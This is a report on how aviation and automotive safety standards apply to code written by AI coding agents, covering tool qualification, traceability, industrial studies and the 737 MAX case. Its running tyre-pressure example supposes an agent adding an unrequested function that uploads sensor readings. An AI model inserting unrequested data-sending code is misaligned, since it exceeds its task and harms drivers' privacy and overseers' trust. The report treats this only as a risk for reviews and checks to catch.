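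The company still has to test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer. For levels A and B, EASA also recommends considering protection that works while the software runs, because static analysis alone may not be appropriate.

Proof can also let a team use an unqualified model with less human checking. If the model writes both the code and the proof, the team relies on the verifier to reject its mistakes. The verifier is a conventional program with fixed rules and falls under criterion 2 or 3. At level A it would need TQL-4 or TQL-5, which are far less demanding than the TQL-1 that a trusted code generator needs. The verifier should still need qualification evidence, because verifiers can have bugs like the one that let Trail of Bits get a bogus proof past Lean.

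### Where the regulators stand

The FAA's 2024 roadmap suggests that language models trained on industry standards might automate software development, testing and tracing with more assurance than people achieve by hand. It warns that the models can invent material or fail to meet some criteria, and it makes research on these uses a high priority. The FAA expected research to show that using AI to assure safety is feasible in three to six years, which would be 2027 to 2030.

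The roadmap also set out two policy documents, with drafts due at the end of 2024. One would tell companies to disclose when they use AI in their systems or to develop documents, and to discuss a route to certification early. The other, a memo on AI used in developing airborne systems, would give the FAA and each company a starting point for discussion. A disclosure rule would fit with Seres's advice that space projects use their software assurance plans to declare any language model.

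Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows three strands of work in Europe for 2024 to 2027: rulemaking, a concept paper and AI-based tools. The first two deal largely with AI that assists pilots and controllers or runs in aircraft. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments as of September 2026, and that a second proposal will adapt the framework to individual parts of aviation.

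The latest draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, came out in June 2026. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), it covers more AI techniques and adds advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present during the operation. The announcement doesn't mention tools that write code. EASA's September paper is therefore much more relevant to a team using a coding agent, although it is a conference contribution and is not binding.

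That paper also leaves "independently" open to interpretation. It doesn't specify whether a second model could do the verifying, or how closely a person must look. In a passage about people who use AI in operations, EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The same concern applies to code review, where an engineer can be in the loop and still approve a thousand lines of generated code in ten minutes.

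A new aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, will not settle these questions. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the two organisations hoped to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026.

The draft covers machine-learning components that run inside aircraft and air traffic systems, up to level C only. The cabin-altitude code is conventional software under DO-178C even if a model wrote it, because a person can still read the line and trace it to L1.

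ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) points to ISO 22440, a draft standard on AI and functional safety with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It is not an aviation standard, so an aircraft manufacturer that wanted to rely on it would first have to persuade the FAA or EASA to accept it.

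## What does automotive safety practice ask of code that a model wrote?

The tyre warning would go into a car, where the main safety standard for electronics and software is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles: Functional safety*. The current edition dates from 2018, before coding agents, so it has no special rules for code that a model wrote. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls the standard "fault-oriented" because it deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems.

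### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers begin with a *hazard analysis and risk assessment*. They imagine a failure in a particular driving situation and rate how badly it could injure people (severity, S1 to S3), how often cars are in that situation (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (controllability, C1 to C3).

The ratings determine the *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard uses a table for this, but adding the three digits gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

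Suppose the tyre software gives no warning while a car travels at motorway speed on a tyre that is losing air. The tyre could burst and kill someone (S3). The team estimates that cars spend between 1% and 10% of their driving time in this situation (E3), and that most drivers could still stop safely (C2). The total is 8, so the warning gets ASIL B. If the team thought low tyres were rarer and chose E2, the warning would get ASIL A and need less evidence.

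The team then writes a *safety goal*, such as "the driver gets a warning before a low tyre becomes dangerous", and refines it into requirements for the system and then for the software. Because the analysis starts from failures, the team has to consider what happens when a sensor fails. The one-sentence prompt didn't mention sensor failure, but this process would probably have produced R3 before any code existed.

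It is less likely to expose a bad threshold, because software that warns at 192 kPa, as specified, isn't malfunctioning, even if 192 is too low. The company has its best chance of noticing the error later, when it has to validate the safety goals on a real vehicle.

### Links and checks

Part 8 of the standard, which covers supporting processes, requires every safety requirement to have an identifier, a status and an ASIL. Each requirement must also link to the requirement or goal it came from, to whatever implements it, and to the specification of its verification. R1 therefore has a link back to the hazard, which shows why the warning exists but not necessarily why the number is 192.

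Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software and requires the team to verify each unit, the integrated software and the finished program on its hardware. At ASIL B, the standard highly recommends requirements-based tests that run every statement and branch. It highly recommends MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in aviation, only at ASIL D. A team may replace a recommended method if it can justify the alternative.

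Verification must also give confidence that the code contains no unintended functions, so a reviewer should question `upload_readings`. If the company wants to keep the upload without assigning it an ASIL, it has to show that the upload can't interfere with the warning, for example by overwriting the warning's memory or taking too much processor time.

Part 8 also requires configuration management, which means controlling the versions of everything used to build the product. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) reports that teams have begun storing model versions, prompts and settings alongside their code, particularly where they must support or certify a product for ten years.

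### How carmakers assess suppliers

Carmakers buy much of their software from suppliers, and many use *Automotive SPICE* to judge how those suppliers develop it. Trained assessors interview the project's staff, read its documents and rate each process on a scale from 0 to 5. Contracts often require level 2 or 3. Automotive SPICE covers software development from analysing requirements (SWE.1) to verifying the finished software against them (SWE.6).

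Automotive SPICE requires two-way traceability, and it requires consistency, meaning that linked items must agree. A link from R1 to a `check_pressure` function that ignores the 10 seconds would meet only the traceability requirement. However, assessors work from samples and may not review that function.

Version 4.0 of Automotive SPICE came out in November 2023. According to *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Omnex, it replaced the word "testing" with "verification", so that reviews and inspections also count, and added a separate validation process. It also added processes for machine learning, but these cover learned components in the car, not models that write the car's ordinary code.

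### Who decides whether the evidence is good enough?

No authority has to approve a company's compliance with ISO 26262, whereas in aviation the FAA or EASA approves the design. The company arranges its own safety assessment and often hires a testing firm such as TÜV SÜD. At ASIL D, the assessor may work for the same company but must be independent of the department that developed the product, including its management and budget. ASIL A requires no such assessment.

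Governments regulate the car itself. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of car before it goes on sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator can investigate defects and order recalls. The tyre-pressure rules in both systems include tests of whether the warning works on a complete car, but they don't require a link from `check_pressure` to R1.

There is therefore no authority that a tyre team can ask for permission to use a coding agent. The team writes its own argument that the agent is safe to use, and its assessor and customer decide whether to accept it.

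### Working out the tool confidence level

Part 8 provides a method for that argument. As itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* explains, the standard does not require companies to qualify every tool. They first decide on each tool's *tool impact*. A tool is rated TI2 if a fault in it could put an error into the product or cause someone to miss one, and TI1 if it could do neither.

They then consider how likely the team is to prevent or detect the tool's errors. This *tool error detection* rating is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. The two ratings give the *tool confidence level* (TCL):

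| Tool impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

A coding agent is clearly TI2, and so is a model that only reviews code, because it could miss an error. The aviation rules are much stricter for a tool that writes code than for one that checks it, but under the automotive rules both have the same impact rating and can differ only in their TD rating.

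To find the TD rating, the team lists the errors that the agent could make and the later steps that would catch them. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues, in *ISO 26262: Tool Chain Analysis Reduces Tool Qualification Costs*, describe a way of modelling a whole chain of tools with its possible errors and countermeasures. A short version for the tyre software might look like this:

| Error by the coding agent | Later check | Confidence of catching it |
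|---|---|---|
| Warns without waiting 10 seconds | A test from R1 holds 191 kPa for 9.9 seconds | High |
| Treats a dead sensor as a flat tyre | A test from R3 disconnects the sensor | High |
| Reads outside its own memory | A conventional analysis tool examines the code | High |
| Uploads the readings | A reviewer looks for code that no requirement calls for | Medium |

The weakest row determines the result, so the agent is at TD2 and TCL2. Suppose the team adds a script that stops the build if the program contains any networking code. The team now has high confidence of catching the upload, which brings the agent to TD1 and TCL1, although the agent itself is no better.

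Siemens describes TCL1 as a "high level of confidence". That confidence comes from the checks, so even a poor model could reach TCL1 if the checks were good enough. A team that then dropped the checks because "the tool is TCL1" would remove the basis for that classification.

The table also can't cover choices that R1 leaves open, such as whether one missing reading restarts the 10-second count.

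### What if another model does the checking?

The standard allows a second tool to count as a check on the first, so a team might replace the reviewer with another model. Suppose the coding agent misreads 50 of 1,000 requirements, and the second model normally misses 10% of errors. If the two models fail independently, five misreadings go undetected.

But language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. If the second model shares 20 of the 50 misreadings, it misses those 20 and 10% of the other 30, so 23 go undetected. Testing the second model on planted errors might not reveal this overlap, because planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make.

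The second model is also a TI2 tool. If nobody checks its verdicts, it is rated TD3 and therefore TCL3. Without a human reviewer, the model that checks the code needs qualification instead of the agent that writes it.

ISO 26262 gives no percentage that separates high confidence (TD1) from medium (TD2), so the assessor has to judge. For errors that come from misreading a requirement, a check by a second model alone hardly justifies TD1. Tests can justify it if a person approved their expected results and a conventional program runs them, but only for the behaviour they cover.

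### Four ways to qualify a tool

At TCL2 or TCL3, the standard offers four methods.

| Method | What the team needs | With a hosted model that its vendor keeps updating |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Records of earlier use of the same version for a similar purpose, including its faults | Each new version starts without a record |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Evidence that the vendor followed a suitable process | The vendor would have to reveal how it trains and changes the model |
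| Validation of the tool | Tests showing that the tool meets its requirements for this use | The team can repeat the tests after each update |
| Development to a safety standard | Evidence that the vendor built the tool as safety-related software | Hardly possible for a general language model |

At ASIL B, the standard highly recommends the first two methods, which don't work well for a model that changes. For tools at TCL3, it highly recommends the last two methods at ASIL C and D.

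Validation is the most practical choice because it doesn't need the vendor's cooperation, as long as the team can tell when the model changes. But it provides limited evidence. If a new version correctly implements all 200 requirements in a carefully checked test set, and future tasks resemble those 200, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%. In a product with 1,000 functions, that would still allow 15 faulty ones. It is usually easier to keep the later checks strong enough for TCL1 than to qualify the model.

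### Generating code from requirements at AUMOVIO

AUMOVIO, a large German supplier, has tested a coding assistant on real projects. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues built it from over 6,000 functions of the company's production code (*Generation and Verification*, 2026). The comments in that code cite requirements by number, and the researchers replaced each number with the requirement's full text. The model then received everything a developer would need to write each function, including diagrams of its intended behaviour.

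They compared several models on 822 functions held back for evaluation and counted how often the code broke rules inspired by car industry standards. The table gives the average number of violations per function for three of the models and for the company's own code.

| Author of the code | Coding rules, C | Architecture rules, C | Coding rules, C++ | Architecture rules, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
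| Qwen3 32B, rules in the prompt | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, also trained on selected company code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rules in the prompt | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the models write better C than the engineers whose code is already in production vehicles, even though every model scored better on the checker. The checker searches the text of the code for certain patterns, such as a test that a memory address is valid before the code uses it. Engineers often leave out that test because another part of the program has already done it, and the checker counts the omission as a violation. The models' prompts also included the rules that the checker applies.

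The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody compiled or tested the generated functions, or checked them against the requirements in their prompts. The study measured style, although it had the data needed to measure whether the code followed intent.

Nine developers then used the assistant for two weeks on their own work. It had separate tools to generate, edit and verify code, and developers could run the verifier whenever they liked. The paper reports that the verifier was the most-used tool, but by only one vote, with four votes against three for each of the others. One developer thought the output always conformed to the rules, and five thought it did most of the time. The researchers did not record how much generated code the developers accepted or how heavily they edited it, so we don't know how much work was left for people.

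### Generating tests from requirements

*Req2Road* (Zyberaj, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), a study at Mercedes-Benz, measured some of that work. It used language models to write tests for a system that detects a child left in a parked car. The system alerts the driver, then escalates in stages, such as adjusting the air conditioning and eventually calling the emergency services.

The models turned 32 of 36 requirements into runnable test scenarios without changes. The other four mostly had vague edge cases or an "or" that didn't list every option, so the attempt also exposed weak requirements. People reviewed everything, spending 1 to 5 minutes per requirement on the scenario, 1 to 3 minutes per scenario on matching it to the car's signals, and 5 to 20 minutes per scenario on the test code. The reviewers needed to know both the system and the programming tools.

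GPT-4o mini chose signals less accurately from a longer list. It found all four correct signals in a list of 16. With the full catalogue of 982, it found two of them and added four wrong ones. The researchers therefore shortened the list before each request.

The researchers ran the air-conditioning test in a real car, with a dummy that played recordings of a crying baby, and it passed. This shows that the generated tests can run on a vehicle. The researchers didn't measure whether the tests would catch a fault. They had also written the software under test themselves, and it covered only what this scenario needed.

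Each test step carries the number of the requirement it checks, but one of these links in the published simulator log is doubtful. A step that expects the escalation to have ended is labelled 04.2, but requirement 04.2, as printed in the paper, requires the system to *continue* the escalation when the battery is low. The label may come from an older numbering. A matrix built from that log would show the low-battery requirement as tested by a step that doesn't involve the battery.

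To handle large sets of requirements, *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (Ayman, Sedik and colleagues, 2026) groups related requirements and generates tests for each group as well as for each requirement. For the tyre software, a group test could cover what happens to an existing warning when the sensor fails, which involves both R1 and R3. But R1 to R3 don't specify what should happen, so the model would have to guess the expected result.

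Researchers disagree about how much people can leave to the models. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked with the truckmaker Volvo Group to automate the testing of over 100 software interfaces, and in *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs* they consider the models suitable for fully automating such work. Zyberaj and colleagues want a person to approve any test that affects a release, which is the safer policy for a tyre warning.

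Formal specifications give a clearer standard of success. In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) had models write code for three industrial cases from the truckmaker Scania and checked it by formal verification. Some of the code was formally correct at the first attempt. This result concerns what the code does, unlike AUMOVIO's violation counts.

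### Clean code that does the wrong thing

Companies commonly require safety-related code to follow the MISRA rules, which restrict how programmers use C and C++. The rules ban constructs that are easy to misread or that compilers may handle differently.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots for C++ code that "implements popular Checksum algorithms" and fully complies with MISRA C++. A checksum is a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect errors in it. A conventional analysis tool then counted the MISRA C++ violations in the code.

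| Model | MISRA violations | Did the code build? | Checksums it implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | No | CRC-32, Adler-32, Fletcher-16 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | Yes | Internet, Fletcher-16, CRC-32 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 25 | Yes, with warnings | XOR, CRC-32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | Yes | Modular sum, Fletcher-16, CRC-8 |
| Meta AI | 67 | Yes, with warnings | CRC-8, CRC-16, Adler-32 |

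The code with the fewest violations didn't build. The counts are a rough guide, since each model answered one prompt and 12 of GPT-4o's violations came from a single line of sample data. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow the rules better.

The last column matters more for intent, though Umer doesn't discuss it in those terms. The prompt didn't name the checksums, and no two models chose the same set. If the user needed CRC-32 because the connected device used it, the programs from Gemini and Meta AI would be useless, and checking the code against MISRA rules wouldn't reveal the problem. Likewise, changing 192 to 92 in the tyre software wouldn't break any rule.

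Code can break many coding rules and still do what people want. According to the ELISA Project, the Linux kernel has millions of MISRA findings, and NVIDIA is experimenting with AI to pick out the ones that represent real risks. Following the rules makes code easier to check against a requirement but doesn't replace that check.

### Will new standards cover coding models?

ISO's *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI that works inside the car, either as part of a function or as a safety mechanism. Its chapter on tools concerns those that engineers use to build AI models. Ordinary C code written by a coding agent falls outside its scope.

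A more general report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, does have a category for AI used only during development, which it calls usage level B. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence: Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text. The report also sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing safety standards can cover them. Deep learning will probably fall into the second or third class, and according to the report, no adequate set of methods is known for the third. The report is guidance and sets no requirements.

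ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set some. Its first part covers AI used "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. That would include a coding agent. The draft also has the appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools that ELISA pointed out. This document is the most likely to help the tyre team, but it wasn't finished by mid-2026. The comment period for its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence: Functional safety and AI systems, Part 3*. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), a notice for a webinar on 30 June, still described the document as a draft that might change.

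In January 2024, UL's *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024) gave 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of ISO 26262 and described plans for more guidance on machine learning and training data. Omnex now expects a second draft in the last quarter of 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. Omnex also lists gaps that the committees should fill, such as validating neural networks, but the list does not include tools that write ordinary code. According to ISO, the comment period for the working draft of Part 8, which contains the rules on tool confidence, closed in March 2026.

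According to ISO's page for another part of the draft, products already under development when the new edition appears will be exempt from it. A team that starts its tyre software now can therefore finish under the 2018 rules, and will have to persuade an assessor that a method designed for compilers and code generators also works for a coding agent.

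## What do these practices miss, and can people keep up with them?

Suppose the tyre team passes its safety assessment. R1 is linked to a hazard, a function and a test, and a verifier has proved that `check_pressure` does what R1 requires. If 192 kPa is too low, drivers will still get their warning too late. Most of the checks compare one written item with another, so they can't catch a mistake in the first item written down.

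Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how much harm such a mistake can do, even in an industry with very strict software rules.

### What the 737 MAX's software had to do

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with earlier 737s.

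The US accident investigator explains how the original version worked in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed too high an angle of attack.
2. It moved the tail to push the nose down.
3. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches and the angle still appeared too high, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

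On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but not fully towards the end, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a faulty sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other one, and 157 people died.

The software seems to have done what Boeing required of it. In *Correctness by Construction*, a discussion among safety engineers, Daniels (2020) counts the MAX crashes among fatal accidents in which software correctly implemented unsafe requirements. Daniels also suspected that the engineers had considered only a single activation of MCAS. This is an outsider's judgement, but Boeing's repair supports it, because the repair changed what MCAS has to do. Fierce Electronics reports that the new version acts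 only if the sensors agree, acts only once, and never pushes harder than the pilot can counter with the control column.

The first version of the tyre code also relied on a bad sensor, but a test written from R3 could expose that. If the requirements had specified relying on the sensor, the test would have counted the wrong warning as correct.

### Why the safety assessment didn't catch it

Aviation relies on the safety assessment to catch unsafe requirements. In its assessment, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

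That rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and counter it. Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the tail movement. A real sensor failure also set off a vibrating control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the pilots on both accident flights, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, didn't react as Boeing had assumed. The crew on that previous flight landed safely after switching off the electric trim.

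A higher rating would have made it much harder to justify relying on one sensor, because the regulations don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. It would also have required more evidence that the code matched its requirements, but a mismatch between them wasn't the problem.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development so that it worked at lower speeds. A reply to Daniels in *Correctness by Construction* (2020) cites a congressional report as showing that Boeing changed the activation conditions without revisiting the hazard. According to the NTSB, however, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after a change in March 2016 and left the rating as it was. If so, the team repeated the check, but with the same assumptions about pilots.

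An international panel of regulators also found that the documents submitted to the FAA didn't evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (quoted in Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). According to FlightGlobal, the panel found that disconnected groups received information about MCAS in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise. Trace links can connect such fragments, but somebody still has to read them together. A coding agent that splits one request into 40 small changes, each with a valid link and its own reviewer, creates the same difficulty.

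Requirements only partly explain the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor. *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2020) identifies four possible flaws in how Boeing developed the software, but it relies on public statements and does not present these flaws as findings.

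### How common are wrong requirements?

Robyn Lutz's classic 1993 paper *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The safety-related errors most often arose because the written requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because people misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system.

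Aviation incidents show a similar pattern. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) examines a published list of computer-related incidents and concludes that in most of them, the software correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen situation.

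These counts leave out coding errors that were caught earlier, so they don't show that programmers rarely make mistakes. By the time an airliner enters service, its software has been through years of reviews and tests that are good at finding coding errors, so a larger share of the remaining errors comes from requirements. Lutz's errors had also survived earlier testing. A team that puts an agent's code into use the afternoon it's written will have plenty of coding and requirements errors. As the team gets better at checking code against requirements, it should expect a larger share of its remaining problems to come from the requirements.

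### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In 2015, the FAA brought together specialists from industry and government to reduce the many objectives in aviation standards to a few essential ones. The result was three *Overarching Properties*, which Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains for NASA:

- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete compared with what people want.
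- **Correctness:** the product does what that record requires, under all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

A product should have all three before anyone approves it. Holloway points out that a product can have correctness even if its requirements are wrong, which appears to have been the case with MCAS.

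Here is what each practice contributes for the tyre software:

| Practice | Intent | Correctness | Innocuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability matrix | Can show who chose 192 kPa and why, if the links go back that far | Shows where to look | Exposes `upload_readings` as a function without a requirement |
| Tests written from R1 to R3 | Writing them can reveal gaps, such as a missing reading during the 10 seconds | Good evidence for the cases tested | Little, unless someone also tests for forbidden behaviour |
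| Proof | Putting R1 into formal language can reveal the same gaps | Covers every input, under stated assumptions | Only if a formal rule restricts the whole program |
| Certification | Safety specialists review the hazards and the derived requirements | Combines reviews and tests, with independent checks for critical software | Reviewers look for unrequested code, and coverage can reveal code that never runs |

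The intent column has the weakest entries. Most of them help people notice a gap, but the team needs a tyre engineer or data from real cars to determine whether 192 kPa is right.

The properties don't remove this difficulty. One of their stated assumptions is that the people involved know enough to express what they want, and a company using the properties doesn't have to justify it. That assumption may be reasonable for an aircraft manufacturer with decades of experience, but it is much weaker for someone who types "warn the driver when a tyre is low" and has never thought about sensors. The properties also require a safety assessment to exist, but they don't include one.

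Innocuity is also narrow, because an impact is unacceptable only if it undermines the safety assessment. Sending tyre pressures to a server could therefore be innocuous even if every driver objected. A team that cares about privacy would have to record "the software sends no data" as something it wants, so that the upload would violate correctness.

Holloway's document isn't official guidance. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes the properties as a way for companies to propose their own means of showing compliance while the FAA gains experience with new technology. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, lists case studies including drones, an autopilot and a tool that generates code from diagrams. In another, a neural network monitored the health of an aircraft battery. The team could show innocuity but not full intent or correctness, because its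 data might not have been representative. Daw and Holloway have both promoted the properties for years, so their claim that projects use them "successfully" needs independent support. The battery example is still encouraging, because the method let the team conclude that its evidence was insufficient.

Daw and Holloway also match the properties to car standards. They mention SOTIF, a standard that covers risks from insufficient specifications even when the system works as designed. SOTIF deals mainly with driver assistance and automated driving, but the tyre team could usefully ask its central question, whether the warning could be unsafe even if everything works.

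### Has certified software ever caused an airliner to crash?

Supporters of aviation's approach often point to its safety record. Levy and Perl (2026) write in *Bounding the Black Box* that "to date" nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Their only source is Rushby's 2011 paper, published seven years before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash.

Daniels wrote in 2014 that nobody had ascribed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. That claim can still hold after the MAX crashes, but only under a narrow definition, in which software fails only when it violates its requirements. By that definition, MCAS probably didn't fail. The claim already relied partly on this definition in 2014, since the same paper mentions a fatal 1993 accident in Warsaw, where an Airbus A320 overran the runway, as a case of software faithfully implementing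 unsafe requirements.

Holloway rejects the narrow definition and believes the aviation industry does too. A product that doesn't do what people intended has failed, even if the mistake was in writing the intention down. Rushby likewise judges failure against what the requirements should have been. By that standard, software contributed to both MAX crashes.

The record therefore supports a more limited claim, that software certified this way very rarely causes a disaster by departing from its requirements. That is impressive, but it covers only the part of the problem that DO-178 addresses, since the safety analysis takes place under other documents. The record doesn't show that certification makes software safe.

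### Does the standard deserve the credit?

Even the limited claim does not explain why the record is so good. Rushby suggests several reasons apart from the standard. Investigators study every accident, and the industry learns from their reports. Aircraft designs change slowly. Few companies build these systems, and most have long experience and a strong safety culture. Engineers who work for the manufacturer but act for the FAA do much of the oversight, and they may know the product better than an outside inspector would.

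Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, make the statistical objection that careful developers may both follow the standard and write safe software, in which case the standard needn't be the cause of the safety. Several participants in a 2014 workshop they organised thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

Direct evidence is scarce. Daniels cites a 2003 study by Andy German that used static analysis to look for anomalies in avionics code and found no significant difference between levels A and B. This casts some doubt on the value of the extra work at level A. But static analysis mostly finds problems in the code itself, so the study can't show whether independent reviewers at level A caught more misread requirements.

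The required failure rates are also too low to confirm by experience. Rushby reconstructs the usual target for catastrophic failures from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, avoiding them all across the fleet requires each to occur at most about once in 10⁹ hours. Being 95% confident of such a rate from experience alone would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or the whole working lives of 300 such fleets.

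More evidence of correctness doesn't translate directly into a lower failure rate, so Rushby connects them by asking how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it operates. Software can fail only if it is imperfect, so:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Aviation certification in effect sets the last term to 1 and relies entirely on the first. Rushby doubts that the software is as good as that implies. Several serious incidents have involved software with far fewer than 10⁹ hours of use, which suggests an overall failure rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Extensive testing of the complete aircraft might by itself keep the last term below 10⁻³. Level A certification would then need to deliver only a 10⁻⁴ chance of imperfection to explain the record. Rushby calls this a rough sketch, since it mixes failures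 per hour with failures per use, but it shows how testing outside DO-178 could account for much of the good record.

Pilots deserve some of the credit too. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 whose flight data unit failed and upset the aircraft in flight. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

This uncertainty about why DO-178B works matters for coding agents because they change the conditions in which the standard is used. Daniels warned that people who don't know why it works could stop doing something that matters. Rushby worried about manufacturers outsourcing software to companies without a safety culture or much unwritten knowledge of the aircraft. An agent could likewise meet every written objective but lack unwritten knowledge, such as an engineer's memory of a near miss ten years ago.

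One partial remedy is to write down what each rule is for. Rushby's example is MC/DC, the strict coverage measure for level A, which makes testing thorough but also forces teams to write detailed requirements and reveals code that no test can reach. An agent that generates tests from the code might achieve the same coverage but lose the other two benefits. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer" Report #3* (2024) describes 20 criteria, each covering one purpose of the development process, which a joint group tried out on the car standard ISO 26262. The regulators designed the criteria to compare standards, but a company could use a similar list before letting an agent take over part of the work.

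Daniels proposed a more useful experiment, in which separate teams would verify the same existing open-source software to different DO-178B levels and count the defects they find for the effort they spend. Adding model-written software to the test would show which objectives catch an agent's mistakes.

### What the evidence costs

Rushby concludes that DO-178B is effective at eliminating coding errors "but it does so at great cost". A rule of thumb for level A software is about $100 a line, with each engineer completing 3 to 12 lines a day. This is only a rough guide, because companies rarely publish the project data needed to check it.

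At those rates, 1,000 lines would cost $100,000 and take one engineer between 83 and 333 working days. A coding agent can write 1,000 lines in minutes, but most of the engineer's time goes into requirements, reviews, tests and records. Writing code faster therefore saves little unless the checking also gets faster.

The cost also explains why ordinary software teams won't adopt level A practice in full. A team building a shopping website with 200,000 lines of code would have to spend $20 million on evidence before its first sale.

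### Can reviewers keep up?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted did not rise.

That is somewhat reassuring, because reversions should have increased if reviewers had been letting through far more obviously broken code. But people revert a change only when they notice something wrong. The tyre software's upload breaks nothing, and a warning threshold set slightly too low might go unnoticed for years. A stable reversion rate is therefore much better evidence about crashes and visible bugs than about intent.

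In small experiments by Fakhoury and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, people often misjudged model-written software on their own but did much better when given selected tests or written requirements. Neither study measured how well experienced reviewers find faults in a large product they know, so the results are a poor guide to professional code review. But the improvements suggest that giving reviewers something to compare the code with helps more than telling them to read carefully.

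Some programmers have concluded that they should stop reading AI-generated code. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses a July post by Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, who reported no longer reading any code that the agents produced. Martin considered this the only way to benefit from their productivity, and relied instead on what the post called "extreme constraints", including several kinds of tests, quality metrics and mutation testing.

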